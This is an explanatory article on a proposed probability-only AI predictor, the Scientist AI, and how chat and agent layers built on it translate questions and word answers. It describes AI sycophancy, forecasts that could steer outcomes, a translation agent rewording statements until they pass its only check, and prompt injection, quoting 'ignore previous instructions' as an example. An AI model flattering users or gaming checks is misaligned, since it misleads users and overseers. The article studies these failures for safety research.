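# Chat assistants, summarizers and agents built on an AI that only outputs probabilities

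## The probability-only predictor and the layers built around it

A probability-only predictor is a proposed kind of AI model that takes a statement about the world and background information, and returns only the probability that the statement is true. It writes no prose and takes no actions. The most prominent plan for one is the Scientist AI, which computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and his Montreal nonprofit LawZero are developing. They offer it as an alternative to AI systems that learn by imitating people and earning their approval.

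Most people want an answer in sentences or a finished task rather than a bare probability. Any product built on the predictor therefore needs other software to turn a person's request into statements the predictor can score, and then to turn the scores into words or actions.

### What the predictor computes

The predictor is a function, written Q(y | x), where y is a proposition and x is the context. A proposition is a statement about the world that is either true or false (LawZero's papers use the term "valid statement"). The context is whatever the question takes as given. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the context might be "the barometer in Montreal fell sharply this morning", and the proposition "it rains in Montreal this afternoon". The predictor returns a probability between 0 and 1, perhaps 0.8, but does not output whether that probability justifies carrying an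 umbrella.

Many ordinary utterances cannot serve as y because they are neither true nor false as they stand. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the main theoretical account of the design, gives the examples "Hello!" and "Red is the best color." Each becomes a proposition when reworded as a statement about a person, such as "Yoshua said hello" or "Yoshua prefers red to other colors."

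The predictor should return the Bayesian posterior, Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ), which is the probability that an ideal reasoner with prior P₀ would assign to y given x and a fixed dataset Dₙ of n observations. The prior spreads probability over possible causal models of the world and favors those with short descriptions. No computer can calculate the posterior exactly across all the statements of natural language, so training only moves the predictor's output, Q, toward it.

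Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest when it approximates this posterior and the effects of an answer have no influence on the answer. An honest predictor can still be badly wrong if it has little data or a bad prior. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, so it has no record of earlier exchanges with a user unless other software adds that history to the context.

### Contextualization and the two syntaxes

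Most of what a model can learn about the world comes from text, which records what people chose to write, whether or not it is true. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview of the project, gives the example of an internet full of pages that say the Earth is flat. A model trained directly on those pages learns to assert that the Earth is flat, and each additional page makes the error harder to correct.

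LawZero's remedy, contextualization, rewrites the training text to attribute claims to their sources and state only verified facts as facts. Every record in the rewritten data takes one of two forms. A communication act records that a source made a claim, with the venue and date, and leaves open whether the claim is true. Factual syntax marks direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements.

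In Bengio and colleagues' example, "The Earth orbits the Sun" is written in factual syntax. A flat-Earth claim is written as a communication act: the Flat Earth Society stated in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². This record is true because the society did publish the claim. A flood of flat-Earth pages therefore becomes many true records of what certain people say. The predictor can explain these records through facts about those people, without raising the probability that the Earth is flat.

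Factual syntax also marks hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed. This is the use that matters for assistants, because it provides a way to ask whether something is true. In factual syntax, the query "The Earth is flat" should return a probability near 0, while "A member of the Flat Earth Society says that the Earth is flat" should return one near 1. The case for an honest assistant depends on the predictor distinguishing these two queries, even though their words overlap almost entirely.

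That is hardest in subjects such as politics or personal relationships, where the data contain many communication acts and few verified facts. A training rule therefore requires that whenever a query involves a record of someone asserting a claim, the candidate explanations for the record include "this claim is true". The predictor has to assign that explanation a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the whole set of explanations accounts for the data. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor factual explanations because they are economical. The single fact that a compound has some property can explain reports by many authors in many places, whereas a model without the fact has to account for each report separately.

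Bengio and colleagues label this expectation an assumption. They suggest testing it with pairs of queries that differ only in syntax, and with paraphrases and translations of the same claim. If it fails, the predictor's answer to a query in factual syntax could reflect what people say when they sound factual rather than what is true. Contextualization is also unfinished, because they specify what it must achieve but supply no complete algorithm. They ask that it treat most ordinary sources as communication acts by default, since any falsehood put into factual syntax would enter training as a fact.

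### Consequence invariance

Contextualization governs the data, while consequence invariance governs the training process. Under consequence invariance, training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers of ordinary chatbots routinely break this rule, because people rate the model's answers and training makes the answers they like more probable. In the Scientist AI, the training objective measures only how far Q lies from the posterior. Developers also may not choose between saved versions of the model based on how each performed after release. If the effects of a released answer later become known, developers can add them as ordinary records to a larger dataset for a future training run.

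The predictor must be able to forecast consequences, including those of its own outputs. For example, a published price forecast can move the market. If training scored such forecasts against later events, it would favor self-fulfilling ones. The design avoids this by treating a released answer as an outside intervention. The predictor is then asked for the probability of y if the system were to output the number q. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such counterfactual questions accurately is an open problem.

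Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x) for every relabeling σ of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all the probabilities in the prior. In other words, the predictor treats two futures alike if they are symmetric under the prior. They prove that the Bayesian posterior has this property, and they require the training process to respect the same symmetry.

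Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker that steps left or right at random along a number line, while published forecasts nudge the direction of each step. To steer the marker to +5, a predictor would have to push it right when it is below +5 and left when it is above. The mirror symmetry rules this out, because any pull toward +5 must come with an equal pull toward −5. A predictor could still steer the marker toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the requirement on training is difficult to test or certify from the outside.

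### From a query to a released answer

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a drug will help against a lung disease. The query goes to the scaffold, the code that calls the predictor and other tools and decides what to release. The scaffold sends the predictor the context and the proposition "this drug is an effective treatment for this disease", written in factual syntax. A single pass through the neural network gives a quick estimate of the probability that the proposition is true.

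For a more careful estimate, the system uses the generator, a component that proposes reasons and hypotheses (Bengio and colleagues call it the Explainer). It might propose the statements "the drug reaches lung tissue" and "the disease depends on an enzyme that the drug blocks". The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, the system uses those probabilities to sample whether each is true or false, and the predictor estimates the probability of the original proposition given the sampled values. The system averages the estimates from several such rounds. For a mathematical conjecture, the generator might supply a proof sketch, and a good sketch can justify much more confidence than an initial estimate.

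Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the generator does not have to be trustworthy, because a misleading or self-serving argument does no damage so long as a neutral predictor evaluates it afterwards. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. The comparison fits best when the system outputs only the predictor's number. Bengio and colleagues also allow the system to return the generator's statements as an explanation, in which case the generator's selection of what to mention reaches a human reader.

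Before releasing an answer, the scaffold searches for a number that would still be correct after people had seen it. The predictor then serves as a guardrail by estimating how much releasing the answer, compared with withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), a scale that makes changes in small probabilities easier to see.) If the increase exceeds a threshold, the scaffold releases a "no prediction" symbol instead of the number.

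The design lets the scaffold bring consequences back into consideration, as long as it uses explicit criteria that people can audit. The scaffold may also call an ordinary AI agent and use the predictor to check the agent's proposals. Bengio and colleagues point out that the whole system can then be an agent even though the predictor is not.

A chat assistant also needs a conversational layer that reads a user's free text and writes free text back. This layer could be a conventional language model, or it could draw on the predictor alone, since next-word predictions can in principle be recovered from the predictor's answers. The formal safety analysis doesn't cover the layer in either case, because it considers only a guarded predictor that releases a number or nothing.

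### Why a bare probability might resist flattery

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, by agreement, praise or omission, at the expense of accuracy. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) traces it to the imitation of human writing and to training that rewards answers users approve of, and the predictor's design excludes both. If someone hoping for praise shows an ordinary language model a restaurant plan, it replies as a person or a highly rated assistant would, which is often encouragingly. The predictor instead estimates the probability that "this restaurant makes a profit within two years", which is a separate proposition from "a friend would call this plan promising". If the owner's hopes appear in the context, they count only as weak evidence about profits. Training doesn't reward the predictor for answers people approve of, so nothing pushes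 the probability upward.

### What the July 2026 safety argument covers

Bengio and colleagues argue separately for the predictor's accuracy and its safety. The safety argument addresses only the danger that training accidentally produces a predictor with a goal nobody specified, whose answers are distorted in ways that advance that goal. The main result, Theorem 5.26 ("Safety under Guardrail"), bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. The bound is the product of the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss and the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

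The proof is short if we assume that such a factor exists. Showing that the product is small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues offer reasons rather than a proof. The harms they have in mind require many wrong answers that fit together, such as the guardrail rating a long run of dangerous actions as safe. They argue that only a tiny fraction of the ways to be wrong have that structure, and that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that would push the predictor toward them. Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. A search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but finding none would not establish the claim.

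Much of what matters for assistants and agents is out of scope:

- deliberate misuse of an honest predictor by people
- adversarial queries, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the system processes
- the safety of agentic scaffolds built on the predictor
- harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power
- deployments in which several predictors interact

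The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so it cannot show that the data were good enough for those estimates to reflect a given hazard. Bengio and colleagues say they only partly solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is ensuring that a model's outputs match what it represents internally.

The theorem does not cover flattering replies from a chat assistant. It is about the predictor, but the conversational layer writes the replies. It also deals with harms that take many coordinated errors, while flattery needs only one sentence.

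### The project in late 2026

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) proposed Scientist AI, which consists of a world model that generates theories and a machine that uses them to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues intended it to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and support safer research on more capable AI. They also warned that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach a goal and feeding back the results.

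Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. In the announcement, *Introducing LawZero*, he questioned whether it is still wise to build AI that imitates humans, including their biases and capacity for deception. The overview by Fornasiere and colleagues followed in March 2026. It presented the pairing of predictor and generator and described the work as under way, with tests of each component planned at increasing scales. The theory paper came out in July.

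Later in July, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. On September 16, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reported that the money will pay for a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada.

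Published experiments are scarce. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experiment and no trained predictor of the proposed kind. In the experiment, researchers masked or added noise to the internal activations of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and found that the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance. Bengio and colleagues do not want to start the predictor from a pretrained language model, though they say that fine-tuning one on contextualized data could provide evidence for the approach.

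The available measurements of the layers around the predictor come mostly from ordinary language models and the people who use them. These layers determine what a user receives. If the predictor gives a probability of 0.2 that the restaurant makes a profit, the layers might tell its owner "probably not", describe the restaurant as "a bold plan with real potential", or sign a lease. Which properties of the probability are preserved in the sentence, summary or action based on it?

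## Translating a user's question into propositions

The conversational layer has to turn a person's message into queries before the predictor can compute anything. Each query has a proposition y and a context x. Bengio and colleagues specify that y is short and that x is a list of statements joined by "and", any of which may contain alternatives joined by "or", but they give no procedure for converting a user's free text into this form. A mistake in the conversion does damage even if the predictor is perfect, because the predictor then computes an accurate probability for the wrong question.

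### From a message to a query

Suppose a user writes: "I stopped my blood pressure pills and feel great, so I was right, wasn't I?"

The conversational layer first has to work out what the user is asking. The message contains two reports (the user stopped the pills and feels great), an inference from them, and a request for agreement. It is unclear what the user claims to have been right about, which may be that they no longer needed the pills or that the pills were making them feel ill.

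The layer next has to deal with ambiguous names, dates and vague words. "My blood pressure pills" could be any of several drugs, some of which are riskier to stop suddenly than others. "Stopped" could mean yesterday or last spring. The layer can search the earlier conversation, ask the user, or leave the detail unspecified and let the predictor average over the possibilities. It also needs to replace "right" with something more definite, such as "the user's blood pressure will stay in the healthy range for the next three months without the pills".

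Anything without a truth value must be reworded or rejected. Rewording an opinion as a statement about the speaker is harmless for "Red is the best color", because few people expect a fact about colors. But it would turn "I was right" into "the user believes they were right", which is almost certainly true. An assistant that reported that probability as the answer would flatter the user, even though the number was accurate. It is better to separate the factual parts of the verdict from the part that depends on values. For a decision about daily pills, the factual parts are what the pills did and what happens without them, while how much the user minds taking one every day is a matter of values.

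The layer then writes y in factual syntax, so that the query is about the user's health, not what a friendly assistant would tell them.

Finally, the layer decides which parts of the message belong in x, and in what form. This choice can reverse the answer.

### A belief entered as fact

The predictor conditions on x, which means it treats every statement in x as true. Let b be the proposition "the user no longer needs blood pressure medication", and let s be the record "the user wrote this message on December 5, 2026", with the message quoted in full. A good translation adds s to x, because s only records a communication act. Adding b instead would make the predictor treat b as true just because the user sounded confident.

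Take y to be the proposition about the next three months. All the probabilities in this example are invented. If b is true, y is very likely, say 0.95. If b is false, y is unlikely, say 0.10. Suppose also that people who send messages like this one turn out not to need their medication 20% of the time, and that the message tells us nothing more about y once we know whether b is true. Then the good translation gives

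P(y | s) = P(y | b) P(b | s) + P(y | not b) P(not b | s) = 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.27.

The poor translation gives 0.95. Other propositions about the same message change by different amounts:

| Proposition (all probabilities invented) | Poor translation: x contains b as fact | Good translation: x records what the user wrote |
|---|---|---|
| The user no longer needs blood pressure medication | 1.00 | 0.20 |
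| The user's blood pressure will stay in the healthy range for three months without the pills | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Stopping the pills has raised the user's long-term risk of a stroke | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| The pills had a side effect that has now gone | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| The user would feel unwell if their blood pressure were too high | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Every number in the middle column is the AI's honest estimate for the query that produced it. The flattery comes from the context, which includes the user's own opinion. An assistant that phrased the 0.95 as "very likely, yes" would be repeating that opinion back to the user as agreement.

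The last two rows show why the layer should ask about several propositions separately. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so feeling great is weak evidence about whether the user still needs treatment. But the user may well be right that the pills were making them feel worse, and a single verdict on "I was right" would hide that. A doctor could address that problem, for example by trying a different drug.

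Recording a true claim as a communication act loses little information. People are usually reliable about what they have done, so the predictor can infer from the message that the user did stop the pills, with a probability of perhaps 0.97. Entering a false claim as fact is much harder to correct, because conditioning on the claim fixes its probability at 1 and the predictor's medical knowledge can no longer lower it.

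Bengio and colleagues also expect attribution to give some protection against prompt injection. An instruction hidden in a web page, such as "ignore previous instructions", would enter the context only as a record that the page contained those words. They caution that an attacker could still target the software that does the attributing. In a chat assistant, that software includes the conversational layer, which reads whatever users type.

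False context can make ordinary language models much less accurate. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on factual questions with and without extra statements in the prompt. False statements cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy fell even when the added statement was true or was the model's own earlier answer, so part of the effect is distraction. A good predictor should be less distractible, but it would follow a false premise by design, so training it better can't fix a bad x.

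Leaving out the user's beliefs would be an overcorrection, because what people say about their own lives is often the best evidence available. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as giving a user's unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves. When a prompt contained both the user's belief and a contradicting claim from an apparently reliable source, models more often gave the source's answer, so they were already using attribution to some extent. Removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models reduced it significantly, but also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Attribution avoids this trade-off in principle, because it keeps the user's statement as evidence for the predictor to weigh.

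### Leading questions

The words "wasn't I?" show the assistant which answer the user hopes for but add no medical information. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) measured how such endings affect 106 language models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 20 everyday decisions with two defensible options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked about both options for each decision, so a model's own preference between them cancelled out.

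Compared with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", the ending "right?" lowered agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and newer models in most families resisted it more. In a smaller test, "isn't it?" had similar effects. Two other results suggest that recent models have not learned to see through leading questions in general. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement by 27 points. When the user stated a preference without any tag ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?"), agreement rose by 24 points over the neutral question, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. One recent OpenAI model agreed 28 points less after "right?" and 48 points more after "I've settled on". Parikh concludes that the resistance depends on the grammatical construction.

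The blood pressure message combines a tag with a decision the user has already carried out, so the two effects could oppose each other. The experiment can't show which would be stronger, or how often models would be wrong, because its questions had no correct answers.

Parikh also tested saved versions of four open models from successive training stages. The gap between "maybe?" and "right?" appeared in all four, but only after the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. LawZero's predictor would skip those stages, but a conversational layer built from a conventional chatbot would have gone through them, so the user's tone could still influence which propositions it writes.

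Developers can use translation to remove the influence of the user's phrasing. *SWAY* (2026), a study of how to measure and reduce sycophancy, cites controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and more so when the user wrote in the first person. A proposition such as "the user's blood pressure will stay in the healthy range" has no tag question and is not in the first person. Translation should produce the same proposition whether the user ends with "right?", "maybe?" or nothing.

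Neutral wording isn't enough if the choice of proposition is slanted. "The user feels better than they did last month" is neutral, relevant and probably true. A layer that queried only this proposition would get a high probability to report, and a reviewer checking the query's wording would find nothing wrong.

### False presuppositions

A presupposition is something a user takes for granted when asking a question. If the user follows up with "Why did my blood pressure go back to normal after I stopped?", they are assuming that it did. The assumption remains in a negated statement. "My blood pressure didn't go back to normal because of my diet" still suggests, on its usual reading, that it went back to normal for some other reason.

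A careless translator would put the return to normal into x and ask about its causes. The generator might suggest weight loss, less salt or a mistaken diagnosis, and the predictor would score each one on the assumption that the return to normal had happened. The user would then get a well-calibrated ranking of explanations for something that may not have happened.

It is safer to turn the presupposition into its own proposition and ask the AI about it first. If, for example, the AI gives "the user's blood pressure is now in the healthy range" a probability of, say, 0.25, the assistant should raise the doubt before discussing causes. Finding the presuppositions is difficult. "My blood pressure pills" presupposes that someone prescribed them for blood pressure, and "stopped" presupposes that the user had been taking them. Checking every presupposition would make conversation impractical, so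 the layer needs a rule for choosing which to check. A reasonable rule is to check a presupposition if the answer would change substantially if it were false.

### Ambiguity and semantic coverage

Some vagueness will remain whatever the translator does. Bengio and colleagues address this with a property they call semantic coverage. A predictor has semantic coverage for a family of queries if it never confidently rules out the intended reading of a statement, unless the data logically justify doing so. Unresolved ambiguity should then appear as uncertainty in the probability instead of leading to a confident misreading.

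The probability of an ambiguous statement can be pictured as an average over its possible meanings. Suppose "I was right" is equally likely to mean "I no longer need the medication" or "the pills had a side effect that has now gone". With the invented probabilities from the table, the predictor should return 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.30.

Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this hedging is useful for safety. If a description of some harm has several interpretations, the predicted probability moves away from 0 and 1, and the system will probably reject the request. An average is less helpful to a person who wants information, though. The user can't tell whether 0.30 reflects medical uncertainty, which more evidence would help resolve, or uncertainty about what they meant, which a clarifying question would settle. Splitting the question into two propositions, with separate answers of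 0.20 and 0.40, is more informative than giving the average.

Averaging the probabilities of a sentence's possible readings doesn't always produce a cautious answer. If the predictor gives every reading it considers a low probability of being true, the average is low too, however ambiguous the sentence is.

Bengio and colleagues include semantic coverage in their definition of an accurate predictor, but they assume that training will produce it. They argue that existing language models already understand language well, and that a misunderstood statement would fit badly with the paraphrases, measurements and contradictory claims elsewhere in the data. They propose testing semantic coverage partly with entailments and contradictions.

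Even a predictor with perfect semantic coverage can account for an ambiguity only if the proposition it receives still contains it. If the conversational layer takes "right" to refer to side effects and writes a precise proposition about them, the query contains no trace of the other reading. The translator therefore has to balance the risk of misinterpreting the user with a precise proposition against the risk of getting an unclear answer from a vague one.

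The predictor itself could help interpret the question. The February 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues describes a system that gives the probability that an answer or an interpretation is true. For example, "By 'right', the user means that they no longer needed the pills" is a statement about the user's intentions that is either true or false. The translation layer could have the predictor score several such interpretations, translate the likely ones separately, and ask the user to choose if none is clearly more likely than the others.

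### Open questions

The question "What should I do about my knee?" doesn't correspond to a single proposition. Something has to propose candidates, such as "physiotherapy will halve the user's knee pain within three months", before the predictor can score them. In the Scientist AI, the generator would propose these candidates.

The assistant can only answer from the candidates the generator proposes. The predictor can give a bad candidate a low score, but its scoring doesn't help when a good candidate is missing. If the user's knee is infected and needs treatment today, but the generator proposes only rest, exercises and a brace, the predictor will score those three accurately and the infection will never come up.

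The word "should" causes a separate problem, because the best option depends on what the user wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injection has a 0.7 probability of halving the pain within a month and a 0.3 probability of letting the user run comfortably in a year, while physiotherapy has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The injection is then the better choice for quick pain relief, and physiotherapy is better for running in a year. A translator that picks one of these goals without asking the user has chosen the treatment before the predictor gives any probabilities.

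A scaffold can reduce the risk of a bad list by drawing candidates from several sources, including medical guidelines. It could also submit a proposition about the list itself, such as "the user's knee problem has a cause that none of these options would treat". A high probability would be a reason to keep searching. The predictor may score this vague proposition less reliably than a named diagnosis, but the score could still reveal an omission. Even with a good list, the scaffold has to choose which scored answers to show. A stricter interface could avoid these problems by accepting only closed questions, but it would turn away much of what people want to ask.

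### Evidence from automatic translators

The closest well-studied task to translating questions into propositions is autoformalization, which turns mathematics written in ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check. It is a demanding test of translation because the formal statement has an exact meaning that researchers can compare with the original.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, gave AI systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate into Lean, a widely used proof language. Lean can check whether a translation is well-formed, or "compiles", but not whether it means the same thing as the textbook statement. They therefore counted a translation as faithful only if two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both scored it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a random sample of another system's output,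 this test agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

An agent built on GPT-5.2, with tools for drafting, searching and checking its work, produced statements that compiled 87.2% of the time, but the judges accepted only 57.7% of all its statements. Human reviewers examined all 67 statements that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. So for at least 24% of the textbook statements, the agent's translation compiled but was wrong.

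One of those errors shows how a translation can closely match the original wording but change the meaning. The textbook stated that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The author assumed that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The translated statement is therefore false, because a set containing only the zero matrix meets all the conditions without containing the identity. Three human reviewers gave the translation faithfulness scores of 10, 5 and 2.

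The agent's tools contributed to the problem. Giving GPT-5.2 Lean's error messages, with no other tools, raised the number of compiling statements from 54 to 203 and the number of faithful ones from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled and failed the faithfulness test also rose, from 9 to 76. The model revised its statements until they compiled, which was the only check it had, and sometimes changed their meaning in the process. Across the setups with error messages, 83% of translations that took one or two steps were faithful, compared with 12% of those that took 19 to 24. A conversational layer that keeps rewording a message until it becomes a valid proposition would risk changing the message's meaning in the same way.

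Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted by GPT-5.2, which accepted 21% of its own in the same setting. Two AI reviewers classed 4 of the newer models' 54 rejected translations as real errors and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by GPT-5.2 as judge. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, and both newer models may have seen the textbooks in training. Zhang and colleagues didn't review the accepted translations, so the overall error rate is unknown. Still, current models appear to make few mistakes of this kind on textbook mathematics.

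Chat messages are harder to translate than textbook statements. A textbook author tries to be precise and defines terms in advance, yet 18 of the 227 statements were false as written or had lost necessary context when extracted. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) argues that judging faithfulness requires context and implicit assumptions outside the statement. It proposes linking each part of the informal text to the matching code and judging every link separately, which would also show where a translation went wrong. *MechAlign* (2026) describes FaithAlign-Gap, a test set that checks whether evaluators notice when they have too little context to judge. A translator of the blood pressure message needs that ability because the message includes no drug name, date or blood pressure reading.

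Forecasting offers evidence closer to everyday language. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a system that writes forecasting questions. Each question has a title, a date by which the answer will be known, and resolution criteria for what counts as yes. The system wrote some questions from news articles, changing names and other details so that the answer would not always be yes. GPT-4o then checked whether each question was clear, precise and about real events, and the system discarded those that failed.

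This produced 2,621 questions with known answers, and Paleka and colleagues found errors in fewer than 5% of the answers they tested. When they applied the same filter to more than 500 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, only 242 passed. People had written those questions to settle bets, so writing a clear proposition is evidently hard for humans too.

In this format, the blood pressure question might become "the average of the user's home readings from December 7 to 13, 2026 will be below 130/80", with instructions for taking the readings. The user and the assistant could both check whether it was true. But it covers one week and one measurement, while the user probably cares about their health over many years. Resolution criteria make a question easier to settle but can make it less relevant to what the person wanted to know.

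### Checks on the translation

A natural safeguard is to translate the query back into ordinary language and ask the user to confirm it: "You want to know whether your blood pressure will stay healthy over the next three months without the pills. Is that right?" This would catch a wrong date, a wrong drug or a misunderstood "right". It works badly when the query contains a false belief, because the user shares that belief. The user in the example may approve the poor translation, "given that you no longer need the pills, will your blood pressure stay healthy?" Translating back can also conceal an error, as with the faulty matrix statement, which would read in English almost exactly like the original.

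Automatic reviewers have a different weakness, which Zhang and colleagues describe with a formula. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, f the share of good translations that the reviewer rejects, and m the share of bad ones that it accepts. The proportion of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

If a reviewer rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones, then 79% of its rejections are real errors when 30% of translations are wrong, but only 8% are when 1% are wrong. If translators improve and the reviewer doesn't, most of its rejections become false alarms, and users who see them have good reason to start ignoring them.

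Paraphrase tests compare the answers to different wordings of the same input. Rewording y tests the predictor, while rewording the user's message tests the translator. Parikh's swap of "right?" for "maybe?" is close to a test of the translator, although "maybe" also slightly changes the question. Paraphrase tests detect sensitivity to wording but miss any error that all the versions share. For example, five rewordings of a proposition about side effects will get matching answers even if the user was asking about strokes.

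A third check asks for the probabilities of both y and its negation, which should add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues score a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. For answers p to y and q to not-y, the score is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

The score is zero when p + q = 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, the threshold for failure. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but those answers score about 0.06 because errors near 0 or 1 matter more to a bettor. Such errors also matter more in medicine, where the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk can change a treatment.

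By this standard, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting sites and 52% of those based on news. It failed the paraphrase check on 56% and 53%, respectively. These figures are out of date for current models, but the study's findings about the checks still apply. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes both checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy the checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate.

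Even more seriously, the negation check doesn't detect false premises introduced in translation. If the translation treats the user's belief in x as fact, the predictor would answer 0.95 to y and 0.05 to not-y. These add up to 1, so the check passes even if x is false, because probabilities conditioned on a false premise are as consistent as those conditioned on a true one.

A check on conditional probabilities works better. It requires the probability of b, multiplied by the probability of y given b, to equal the probability that both are true. In the study, a forecaster's failures on this check were among the best predictors of its accuracy, with correlations of 0.92 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 for those based on news, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for the negation check. For the blood pressure message, the probability that both are true should be 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. To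 check this, the scaffold has to take b out of the context and ask how probable it is, and the answer of 0.20 exposes the assumption that the poor translation had hidden. The scaffold can do this only for beliefs it has recognized as beliefs, so the check still depends on the conversational layer reading the message carefully.

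## Turning probabilities into prose, and how flattery returns

Suppose a user describes a plan to sell houseplants by subscription and asks, "What do you think of my business plan?" The conversational layer translates the question well, and the predictor gives the proposition "this business will be profitable within three years" a probability of 0.10. (This figure is invented, as are the others about the houseplant business.) Software now has to write a reply. There are three main ways to do it:

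- **A language model writes.** An ordinary language model, trained on human text and people's approval, receives the probability and puts it into words.
- **The predictor writes.** The scaffold asks the predictor what a speaker would say next and builds a text from the answers.
- **A generator drafts and the predictor checks.** The scaffold releases only sentences that the predictor has scored.

### Four wordings of a 10% chance

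| Wording | What it adds to the probability |
|---|---|
| Plain: "The business has about a 10% chance of being profitable within three years." | Nothing |
| Vague: "The business is unlikely to be profitable within three years." | A word that covers a range of probabilities, so the user has to guess the number |
| Hopeful: "It won't be easy, but with good execution the business could be profitable within three years." | A condition that the predictor never scored, the word "could", and an encouraging ending |
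| Flattering: "I love this! You've clearly done your homework, and passionate founders like you are the ones who beat the odds." | Enthusiasm, praise, and claims about the user in place of the chance of success |

The vague wording is accurate but loses information. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "unlikely" for any probability from 0 to 33%.

The hopeful wording isn't false, because a business "could" succeed at any probability above zero. The same sentence would also fit a plan with a 60% chance of success.

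Perhaps the flattering claim is true, and every founder who beats the odds is passionate. But if 90% of the founders who fail are passionate too, learning that this founder is passionate raises the chance of success only from 10% to 11%.

### A language model as the writer

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested something close to the first arrangement. They simulated a forecasting model's output as lists of 100 probabilities and had nine language models describe each list with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The forecasts concerned floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and sightings of the northern lights.

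GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, chose the same phrase every time for a given likelihood, and its choices were on average 0.08 away from the values experts attach to those phrases. Most of the other models were off by 0.24 to 0.41, and all nine tended to overstate how likely the event was. Giving the models exact summary figures instead of the lists didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models' difficulty was in choosing the words.

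All the models were worse at describing how firm a forecast was than how likely the outcome was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood but 0.37 for uncertainty, or 0.57 under a different way of measuring uncertainty. The models mostly used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". This matters for the Scientist AI, which Bengio told 80,000 Hours could give a confidence interval around each probability. The reply should differ depending on whether a 10% chance is based on thousands of similar businesses or on very little evidence.

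*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative probability phrases, and that using a larger model doesn't reliably fix this. If a model takes "unlikely" to mean 25% and readers take it to mean 15%, the model would understate a 25% chance by calling it unlikely. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found the opposite error, so the direction may depend on the task.

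Errors in free text may also follow what suits a story. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulated world in which one model narrated the remaining budget to another. Of the 407 times the narration contradicted the true quantity, 387 understated what was left, mostly when resources were plentiful. The narration was accurate in real crises. The result comes from one narrator in one simulated world, so it is only a hypothesis about other models.

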